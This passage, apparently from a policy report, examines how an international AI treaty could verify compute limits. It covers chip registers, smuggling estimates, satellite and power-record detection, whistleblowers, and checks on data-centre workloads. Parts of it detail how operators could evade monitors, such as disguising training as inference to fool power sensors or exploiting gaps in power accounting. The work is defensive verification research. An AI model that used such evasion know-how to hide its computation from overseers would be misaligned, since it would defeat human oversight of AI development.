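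These deadlines closely match how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the limit at full speed: 1.2 days for 10,000 chips, 12 days for 1,000, 117 days for 100 and two years for 16. Real clusters run more slowly, so inspectors would usually arrive before a banned run could finish. But the timetable assumes authorities know where the clusters above 1,000 chips are when the agreement starts. The ISIA draft's 120 days for everything, including the smallest clusters, looks optimistic by comparison.

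### Comparing the register with the factories

A register contains only what owners have reported. Inspectors could test it against the number of chips that factories have made, much as nuclear inspectors compare the material entering a plant with the material leaving it:

unexplained chips = chips made − chips registered − chips in transit − chips destroyed − small holdings exempt from registration

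The first number is unusually easy to get because so few companies are involved. Besides TSMC and ASML, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Only these three make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory in leading AI chips. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins memory to processor. Inspectors could check several companies' records against each other, since memory sales should roughly match the number of finished chips.

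The ISIA would follow each chip from the making of its memory and processor through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a registered cluster. Any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today because it would be too large and complex. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that the concentrated chip supply chain should be much easier to monitor than the nuclear one, since there are already nine nuclear powers.

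Even so, a small error in the count could matter a great deal. If factories had made 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors could account for 99% of them, 100,000 would be missing. At 40% utilisation, those could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, around 300 times the limit in MIRI's drafts. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also reports that Colossus 1, the largest AI data centre in the world in September 2024, had a capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents at that time.

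Inspectors could not tell from the number of missing chips alone whether one owner had hidden 100,000 or thousands of owners had lost track of a few each. Serial numbers would let them trace the missing chips to their last known buyers and see whether those buyers had anything in common.

### How good the count is today

Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, estimate that the world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to a particular company. Of the rest, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they use as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is probably far too high, since it would require one owner to hold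 nearly all the unexplained chips.

The stock has also grown since then. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock grew at the same pace, it would now be close to 50 million H100-equivalents, and a 1% gap would be about 500,000.

Public data are not accurate enough to find a gap of 1%. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping error that had inflated its total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The data also include chips that are not yet running, because sellers record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, and the chips may not start work for weeks or months. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. A one-month delay would leave about 650,000 of them in transit. An inspectorate could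 do better than Epoch AI because it could demand the sellers' records and follow individual chips, but it would need that access from the first day.

Smuggling gives real-world evidence of how many chips can disappear. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's computing power. The estimate's 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

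Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled into China using two methods. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each. The median estimates were 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively.

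Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both later estimates borrowed from CNAS's method.

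One alleged case shows how chip accounting would work. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI's model doesn't rule out that none did. Mismatched customs records can also be a warning. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

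These discrepancies came to light without a treaty, which is encouraging, but only after the chips had moved, in some cases long after.

Chips could also help report their own location. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a chip that answers signals from servers in known places. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is near the server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues consider current chips too insecure for this method to work against a determined state. The method would probably be more useful against smugglers.

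### What satellites can show

Satellites can photograph a site without the host country's permission, and the photographs reveal AI data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s turn about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity into heat. At that scale operators typically use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such equipment is unusual on so small a building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

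Smaller clusters look much more ordinary:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Where else it is common | Data centres worldwide with at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Somewhere between the other two rows |
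| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Commercial buildings of every kind | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten quote the counts from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. The counts include data centres of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. This is the best available measurement of how well such detection works, but it was a single small test, and the results might be worse for sites whose owners had tried to conceal them. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they don't publish their results.

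False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed sites. A program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce a thousand false leads for every million buildings it scanned. The ISIA draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so analysts would have to rule out nearly all of these leads by other means.

Satellite images are more reliable once analysts know where to look. In an August 2026 image of a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI could tell that one building was operating because the cooling towers showed coloured streaks, which moving fans leave in such images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at 170 MW and about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

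The second of those figures depends on which chips the analyst thinks are inside. At the 1 kilowatt per chip that Koopmanschap and Barten use for H100s, the same 170 MW would support about 170,000 chips. An analyst who guessed the wrong chip could therefore be wrong by a factor of two. Thermal images have a similar limit, because they show that a building gives off heat but not what produces it.

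The largest open dataset, compiled by the research institute Epoch AI, has improved quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had earlier located 15% of the world's AI chips. By September 2026 the dataset covered an estimated 44% of AI computing power at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and it has since grown to 99 sites. Epoch AI did this without any right to enter buildings or demand documents.

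Epoch AI learns of data centres mostly through company announcements, news reports, existing databases and social media, then uses images to measure them. This method favours sites whose owners are happy to talk about them, so we can't assume that outsiders could find 44% of the hidden sites. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reasonably concludes that images should be one method among several, used as an independent check on permits and company statements.

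### Electricity, permits and suppliers

Unlike an ordinary office, which uses much less power at night, a large AI data centre draws power around the clock, so a utility could search its records for large, steady loads. This search would also find cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories that run day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, and the largest use up to 500 MW each.

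Power records can narrow the search for big sites but can't complete it. They are of little use for finding a cluster of 100 H100s, which uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, because there are millions of such businesses. They also depend on the utility, which the government of a suspected country may own. Analysts can still look for transmission lines and substations from outside the country. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every site with unusually high power consumption, including all aluminium smelters and desalination plants. There are few enough of these sites to make this feasible, but the visits would have to be routine, since 20 challenge inspections would not be nearly enough.

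Building permits can reveal a site before it has any chips. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI used land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment to estimate the size of American sites. One of them, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, has cost $18 billion to build so far and draws about 691 MW. Turbine permits are especially useful for sites that generate their own electricity and so draw less from the grid. Permits can overstate what gets built, because developers apply for projects that they later shrink or abandon. They help much less in countries that don't publish them.

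Suppliers' records could also help the body find data centres. A large site needs transformers, chillers and network switches, and the companies that sell this equipment keep records of where it went. A supplier may not know what a building is for, but an order for cooling equipment from a customer with no registered chips would give the body a reason to inquire. Large chip orders already attract attention. One broker told reporters that a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company had triggered a compulsory visit by Nvidia's staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI reports that the chips were smuggled anyway, so site visits need effective follow-up.

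### Whistleblowers and interviews

Large data centres require many people, and some of them tell outsiders about the projects. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of roughly one gigawatt at Ulanqab. Bloomberg learned of the site from people who knew the project, although DeepSeek had not announced it. Some of the buildings may not open until late 2027 or 2028, so in this case these sources gave more than a year's warning.

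The ISIA draft would encourage such people to come forward by requiring states to protect them and their families from retaliation, treat any confidentiality agreement that stood in the way as void, and offer asylum. The protection would cover contractors, suppliers and officials as well as employees, since a technician who installs cooling equipment may know as much about the size of a project as the researchers do.

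Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. They say the programmes' effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. If each member of staff had a 0.5% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 63% with 200 staff and about 10% with 20. The 0.5% is invented, and in a country that jailed informants the real figure could be close to zero.

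A tip can be wrong because an employee misunderstood a lawful project, or because a rival company or government made it up. Inspectors would want serial numbers, photographs or purchase records before acting on one.

Inspectors could interview staff separately, without waiting for anyone to volunteer, and compare their answers about what a site contains. The ISIA draft also proposes monitoring the jobs and whereabouts of people who have worked on restricted research. The relevant group may be small. In 2025 David Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence, estimated that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with the computing budget for a frontier model. If several of them left public life at once, inspectors would have reason to ask what they were working on, though they might simply have retired or started companies. Tracking people is a serious intrusion,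 and it would become less useful if AI systems took over more of the research.

Baker and colleagues think interviews could expose violations through inconsistent stories, but they again say it is unclear how well this would work, because some people are good at lying. Better lie detectors might help, although governments could abuse them.

### National intelligence services

States would also have their own sources, such as spy satellites, intercepted communications and cyber operations, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. Under the ISIA draft, states would use these tools to check on each other and pass what they learned to a special division of the agency. They would also promise not to interfere with one another's tools or conceal anything from them, as the United States and the Soviet Union first did in 1972.

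Intelligence services can probably find things that an inspectorate can't, because they may read a ministry's messages or recruit someone inside a secret programme. They know the limits of their own evidence, but other states have to take it on trust, because a government may refuse to reveal how it learned of a site in order to protect its source. Baker and colleagues list the difficulty of outside checking as a main drawback, along with the adversarial nature of spying. An inspectorate could help by using a secret tip only to choose where to look, then gathering evidence it can show everyone.

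Even well-informed intelligence services can disagree. Brundage observes that the United States and Israel agreed on most of the facts about Iran's nuclear programme but apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. With AI, intelligence services could similarly agree that a large data centre exists but disagree about its purpose.

### How likely is detection?

There are few published estimates of the odds of catching a secret AI project. Scher and colleagues rate each detection method as very useful or somewhat useful for clusters of a given size, and Koopmanschap and Barten mark the sizes at which each method stops working. Both sets of ratings are carefully considered judgements and don't give detection rates.

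Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling assumes that journalists and investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a median of 25%. Epoch based this partly on research into other crimes, which found detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. The rate may be lower for a state project, because smugglers expose themselves when they look for customers, and a government buying chips for itself doesn't need to. On the other hand, journalists and investigators have been working without an inspectorate, which might detect more.

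Several weak methods could be strong together. If three methods each had a 40% chance of finding a site, and their failures were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one would succeed. But failures are often connected. A cluster too small for satellite analysts to notice is also unlikely to stand out in electricity records. If those two methods always failed together, the combined chance would fall to 64%. Combining methods that depend on different things, such as purchase records, images and informants, therefore makes sense.

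Brundage expects that a monitoring body could track the world's ten largest data centres because each involves billions of dollars. He thinks the top 100 would be much harder to track, and the top 1,000 harder still. This fits the satellite results, though a body with good purchase records might be able to track more of the smaller ones.

Detection also has to come soon enough to be useful, which is one of the tests War on the Rocks applies to an AI agreement. The 100,000 missing chips in the example would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, and no inspectorate could find a site and act in that time. The same chips would need almost five months for a run as large as Grok 4's, so inspectors would have a real chance of stopping it before it finished. Construction gives more warning, since even the fastest large projects take a year or more to go from empty land to a working data centre. Inspectors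 would do best to look for buildings and purchases, because the limit may already be broken by the time the chips are running.

### The hardest cases

Most methods based on buildings would work less well against a project that spreads its training over many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might work together on a large run, so they prefer to track chips rather than search for data centres. A chip has a serial number and a buyer wherever it is, and dividing a cluster does not reduce the number of chips missing from the register. Spreading a project out also involves more landlords, deliveries and staff. MIRI's drafts would also restrict research into distributed training, because every improvement in it makes this detection problem worse.

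Military facilities are also difficult to identify, because an unexplained building with its own power supply is normal on a military base, though it would be suspicious in a business park. The state controls the airspace, may not publish permits, and can imprison staff who talk. Satellites can still photograph the site, and Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels.

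That argument is weaker for a country that makes its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory is limiting Huawei's production. But Horinger, with its 81,000 H100-equivalents, runs on Huawei chips, so Chinese production is already large enough to supply a site almost as large as the one in the example. Monitoring TSMC would not reveal such a site. Inspectors would need the same access to China's chip and memory factories as to those in Taiwan and South Korea, and Chinese inspectors would presumably expect equal access to factories in the United States.

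Chips bought before the treaty may be the most serious gap. If monitoring of new production worked perfectly, hidden clusters could contain only older chips, and inspectors would have a fixed number to find. But smuggled chips alone may amount to several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, and their owners have already evaded one set of controls. A cluster of working H100s would also reach a fixed limit on operations as quickly in 2030 as in 2023, and better algorithms would let it do more with the same number of operations.

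Inspectors could recover some of the history of chip sales from manufacturers' and distributors' records for the past few years. Scher and colleagues also propose that governments buy unregistered chips, including broken ones, to give owners a reason to hand them in. Both measures work better for companies and universities than for a state that wants to keep a reserve of chips. Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking chips and locating large clusters before any agreement exists, because chips left untracked now will be harder to trace later.

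## How could inspectors tell what a data centre is doing?

Inspectors who have found a data centre and counted its chips still don't know whether it is breaking the rules. The same 10,000 H100s could train a new model this month, answer customers' questions the next and then simulate the climate for a university. The cooling and the electricity bill might look much the same throughout. That many chips can pass MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so nearly every large commercial site could break it at any time. Unless states wanted to close all these sites, inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing.

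The usual approach goes back to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that Shavit adapted an existing technique for proving that someone had trained a model so that regulators could use it. Software on each chip would save a copy of the model from time to time and send inspectors a fingerprint of it. The inspectors would then examine records from a sample of chips, using a neutral computer that both sides trusted. Most later proposals keep this basic plan and add ways to catch an operator who lies.

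### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues break the inspectors' task into four questions:

1. Did the operator do the work it declared, in the way it declared?
2. Does that work comply with the rules?
3. Does the declared work account for all the computing at the site?
4. Does anyone have a large cluster that is missing from the register?

Chip tracking and the search for hidden sites deal with the missing clusters. At a known site, once inspectors know which model, code and data the operator used, they can run whatever tests the rules require to check that the declared work complies. The harder part is making sure that the declaration is both true and complete. An operator could truthfully describe a small training run but leave out a banned one on other machines. It could also account for all its chips' time but falsely list the banned run as serving customers.

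A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so Baker and colleagues want several independent methods for each question. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that record the traffic between them, and sensors combined with re-running some of the work. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services.

These methods were designed for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. That is roughly the scale of the EU's threshold, which is ten times the limit in MIRI's drafts. Methods that work well at that scale may be too imprecise for projects near MIRI's limit.

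### Security features in the chips

The most direct method is to have the chips record their own work. This relies on secure boot, a feature many chips already have in some form. When the chip starts, it checks the digital signature on its basic software and runs only approved versions. The approved software then logs which code, data and model the chip is using, and signs the log with a secret key stored in the hardware. Inspectors could read the log and use the signature to confirm that it came from that chip and that nobody had altered it.

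A related feature, confidential computing, hides a computation even from the owner of the machine. Inspectors could use it to test a company's model without being able to copy the model, and without the company seeing the test questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. The pilot showed that the method can work when everyone cooperates, but catching a government that is trying to cheat is much harder.

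If the features were secure, this method would leave the smallest margin of error, because it records the computation itself. But the features' security record is mixed at best. Baker and colleagues describe several cases in which individual researchers with little money defeated the protections of leading companies. A state would have far more money and would have the chips in its own buildings. Trust between rivals is also a problem, since Chinese inspectors might not believe the log of a chip that an American company designed.

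Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has many times that number of H100-equivalents. On-chip security therefore looks more promising for future chips than for existing ones.

### Recording the traffic

A model too large for one chip has to run on many, which constantly exchange data over cables. A device called a network tap can copy this data as it passes. Baker and colleagues suggest that taps could log a random sample of the exchanges. Inspectors would then compare the sample with what the declared work should produce. Both sides could examine the taps before installation, and the taps would work even if the chips themselves were poorly secured.

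The fastest links between AI chips are often inside proprietary equipment, which the manufacturers would have to redesign to let inspectors tap them. Taps placed further away, for example between racks of servers, are easier to install but miss much of the traffic. Encrypted traffic is also useless to inspectors unless the operator gives them the key.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the boundary of the site instead of the links between chips. A device on every cable connecting the data centre to the outside world would calculate a hash of all the data passing in or out. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the inspectors could pick some hashes at random,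 and the operator would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that the declared work generated them.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false records, whatever the total amount of traffic:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^(number of checks)

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The device would also rewrite parts of the traffic where an operator could hide messages. Passive optical splitters would let each side confirm what the other's equipment was sending, so neither would have to trust a processor made by its rival.

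This is a detailed design, but nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is cheap for arms control. Even if someone built it, the device wouldn't stop a secret training run inside the building. It would only make it hard to send the results out over the cables, so the building would still need guards and cameras to stop anyone from carrying them out on a disk.

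### Telling training from other work

Sensors are the least intrusive of the technical methods. In each training step, a chip makes a prediction, calculates how to correct the model's parameters, and then updates them. A chip that only serves users just makes predictions. During each update, a training chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its current dips briefly.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other tasks. A program that learned from these recordings could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of its training data.

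The researchers then acted as a dishonest operator, disguising training as inference in four ways and making another 680 recordings. They tested the program on each disguise after it had learned from the other three but not from that one. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, it detected 48% to 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the dip during updates raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. With the largest slowdown, an operator would need more than three times as many chips to finish on time.

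Instead of buying probes, inspectors could read the sensors already built into chips. Gargiulo and Kulp report that Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari tried this in 2026 and reached about 98% accuracy on average, but only 43% against the hardest disguise they tested. However, the operator's software reads those sensors and could report false values. Readings from the inspectors' own external probes are much harder to falsify in this way.

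A program that learns from known disguises may still miss a new one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested a monitor on a single H200 GPU, using recordings of only the permitted work, which was serving users and sitting idle. The monitor raised an alarm whenever the chip's supply current differed from those recordings. The test day contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training, some as short as five seconds. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

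That is an impressive result for one chip, but a false alarm every 8.8 hours on each of 100,000 chips would mean more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be different, since one alarm is too few to estimate it reliably. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once, which a large training run would probably trigger. Nobody has tested whether this works across a cluster.

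The monitor also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so they notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign that it is failing. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chips during the recording and then test the monitor by running training of their own, although Kimpson found that this test does not expose every kind of tampering.

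Both experiments used ordinary training and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning could be harder to recognise, because the model produces many attempts at a task before each update, and producing them is inference. This seems the most important gap in the evidence, because developers now put much more of their compute into reinforcement learning. A sensor would also be little help in distinguishing a customer chatbot from a large team of automated researchers, since both run inference.

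### Measuring how much work was done

To check that a declaration is complete, inspectors need to know how much work the chips did as well as what kind. Every operation uses electricity, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that electricity use is a poor measure of the amount of work when the operator is trying to cheat. The energy per operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could do the declared work with less energy and use the energy it saved for undeclared work.

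They expressed the uncertainty as a share of the work a machine could do at full speed, using measurements on A100s, the NVIDIA chips that came before the H100:

| What the inspectors have | Hidden work they could not rule out |
|---|---|
| A power meter and the number format of the declared work, worst case | 1.16 times the machine's capacity |
| The same, in a disguise they actually carried out | at least 0.41 |
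| The same, plus re-running the declared work and several strict assumptions | 0.059 |

The worst case exceeds 1 because the hidden work could use a simpler number format, which the chip processes faster. The lowest figure applies only if inspectors know how fast the chips' clocks are running, and no method of checking this without trusting the operator is ready for use. It also assumes that the hidden work resembles the measured language-model calculations. The realistic figure today is therefore much closer to the top of the table than the bottom.

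### A worked example

Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s at a registered site, and the limit on a training run is 10²⁴ FLOP. Over a 90-day inspection period, the company declares one training run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP and says that the chips otherwise served an existing model to customers. The inspection could go like this:

1. **The company declares the run.** It gives the code, the training data, the size of the model and the dates. At 40% utilisation, the run should take all 1,000 chips about 23 days.
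2. **It commits to its records.** The software divides the run into 1,000 segments of about half an hour each. At the end of each segment it saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the model and of the settings needed to continue. The company keeps the checkpoints and sends the inspectors a hash of each, together with a hash of the data used. It can no longer change a record without the hash giving it away.
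3. **The inspectors choose segments at random.** They draw 30, but only after all the hashes have arrived, so the company cannot prepare just the ones they will check.
4. **They re-run them on a trusted machine.** Starting from the saved checkpoint, they repeat the half-hour of training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. On 64 H100s, all 30 segments would take about 11 days.
5. **They add up the time.** The site had 2.16 million chip-hours available. Training explains 560,000 of them. After re-running a sample of the customer work in the same way, the inspectors estimate that it needed 1.3 million. That leaves 300,000 unexplained, or 14%.

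*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' claims about the models they train, follows the same sequence of commitment, random choice and re-running. It draws the random numbers from a source that doesn't exist until the scientist has committed to the records. The trusted machine would be what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspectors would supply and guard its chips, and the operator would control what information could leave.

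Thirty checks work well against extensive falsification. If the company had falsified 100 of the 1,000 segments, the inspectors would have about a 96% chance of choosing at least one of them. If it had falsified only ten, the chance would be 26%, and the inspectors would have to re-run about 275 segments, more than a quarter of the run, to raise it to 96%.

The 300,000 unexplained chip-hours are more worrying. At 40% utilisation they could yield about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A separate run of that size would be within the limit, though far above the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's drafts require a report. If the company had used the chip-hours to continue training the declared model, that run would have totalled 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and been illegal.

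Inspectors might not be able to tell from a power meter what the site is doing. At full speed, the site could perform 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the period. If the A100 results also applied to H100s, the uncertainty would be as much as 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP even under the strictest assumptions, and at least 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the company could repeat Kimpson and colleagues' disguise. A probe on each chip would be more useful, because Kimpson's monitor can distinguish an idle chip from one that is training by the pattern of the current.

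The amount of computing that inspectors could miss grows with the size of the site. At a site with about 2,200 H100s, an uncertainty of 5.9% could hide 10²⁴ FLOP over 90 days, enough for a complete banned run. Most sites that matter are far larger. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, a site would need about 220,000 H100s to hide a banned run this way. Accounting by power alone therefore works much better for the thresholds in American law than for those in MIRI's drafts.

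### What a mismatch would prove

A re-run almost never matches the original exactly, even when the operator is honest, because computers round their results and different chips can round differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that these small differences can build up over a long run until the final models differ. Re-running only short segments gives the differences less time to grow. *SciCheck* measures how far the repeated result is from the recorded one, relative to how much the model changed during the segment, and accepts a small gap. Inspectors have to set a limit on that gap that is loose enough to avoid accusing honest companies but strict enough to leave little room for cheating.

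A gap well beyond rounding error would show that the recorded code and data did not produce the recorded result. The cause might be a damaged file, a faulty chip or the wrong version of some software, so inspectors would repeat the test and ask for an explanation. If many segments failed on more than one machine, inspectors could reasonably conclude that the declaration was false, though they still wouldn't know what the chips had been doing.

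Unexplained chip-hours or electricity use are weaker evidence. Badly written software wastes chip time, broken chips sit idle until they are repaired, and cooling uses more power in hot weather. In the example, the unexplained 14% could be a hidden training run or a quarter's ordinary waste at a badly managed data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous findings in stages, starting with questions and moving on to a closer investigation, more intrusive monitoring or a temporary pause.

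The clearest case would be a company that sent a hash and then refused to produce the record behind it. It could plausibly claim to have lost one file, but not dozens. Nuclear inspection offers a precedent for treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

Even if re-running the declared work produced a perfect match, other work could have run alongside it. An operator might also invent records of training that never took place, to cover hours used for something else. Baker and colleagues think further tests could expose such fakes, but this is still a research problem.

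### What is ready

Much of this was only theory when Shavit wrote in 2023. By the end of 2026 researchers had tested several parts, mostly on single chips or small models:

| Method | What exists | What is untested | What is still to be built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Secure boot and confidential computing on some commercial chips | Resistance to a state that owns the chips | Tamper-resistant chips that count their own operations |
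| Traffic recorders | A full design for the boundary of a site | Any device at a real data centre | A demonstration device, and new hardware for links between chips |
| Power sensors | Good results on one chip at a time | Whole clusters, reinforcement learning, and operators who adapt to the detector | Tamper-proof sensors, perhaps one for every chip |
| Re-running samples | Working software for small models | A frontier training run | Trusted clusters, and tests for invented records |

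Re-running has made the most progress. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system that records every update during training and replays a random sample. Liu and Sharma built it to help researchers trust each other's results, not to enforce treaties, but the problem is much the same. They tested it on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. For the largest, the system made training at most 19% longer and increased memory use by at most 11%.

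A delay of 19% would add 17 days to a 90-day run, which companies would dislike but could probably accept. It is less certain that the method would work on large models, since DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters to process a single token. To save time, the practical version also relies on a protected program on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour. That assumption may be reasonable for a university, but it is risky when the trainer is a government.

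In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware methods by how close they were to use. Physical inspection and rough measurements of a site's power were ready. The methods a treaty would need most, counting operations on the chip and proving how a model was trained, still needed more research. The software Liu and Sharma released five months later suggests that the rating for proof of training is a little too pessimistic, at least for small models.

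Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure governance features for the chips themselves, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If the companies started now, the features would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Sensors and traffic recorders could be in place sooner because inspectors could add them to existing machines, but if every chip needed its own sensor, manufacturers would have to make tens of millions of them.

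Scher and Thiergart similarly judged in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of development, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Governments could get these methods sooner by funding the work before they agree on any limit. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues include faster development of verification technology among seven areas for American action, although they are unsure whether slowing AI development would be worth the drawbacks.

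### When the checks are not good enough

An agreement that took effect in the next few years would probably have to rely on simpler measures. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven would send inspectors to the site, but only three would re-run declared work. Inspectors can confirm that the registered chips are still there, watch who goes in and out, and seal equipment, but they can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it.

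Inspectors could, however, limit what the chips can do by capping the speed of the links between groups of chips. When a training run is spread over many groups, they normally have to exchange corrections to the whole model repeatedly. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes. Serving text to customers takes far less data. Sending 50 tokens a second to each of a thousand users, at about 200 bytes per token including the packaging, would take 10 megabytes a second. A cap of 100 megabytes a second would not slow the service to those users, but each exchange of corrections would take more than half an hour.

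Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which chips are in groups of 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. They think it would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. Ansari is more doubtful and rates limits in the chips themselves as still speculative, though limits on outside equipment could come fairly soon. Developers are also finding ways to train with much less communication, and start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Ansari found no published analysis of what speed limit would prevent frontier training while allowing other large scientific computing.

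A group of 128 H100s could also reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months. It would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵. Slow links could therefore work quite well for a few years under a 10²⁵ limit like the EU's threshold, but under MIRI's 10²⁴ limit they would mainly give inspectors time to visit.

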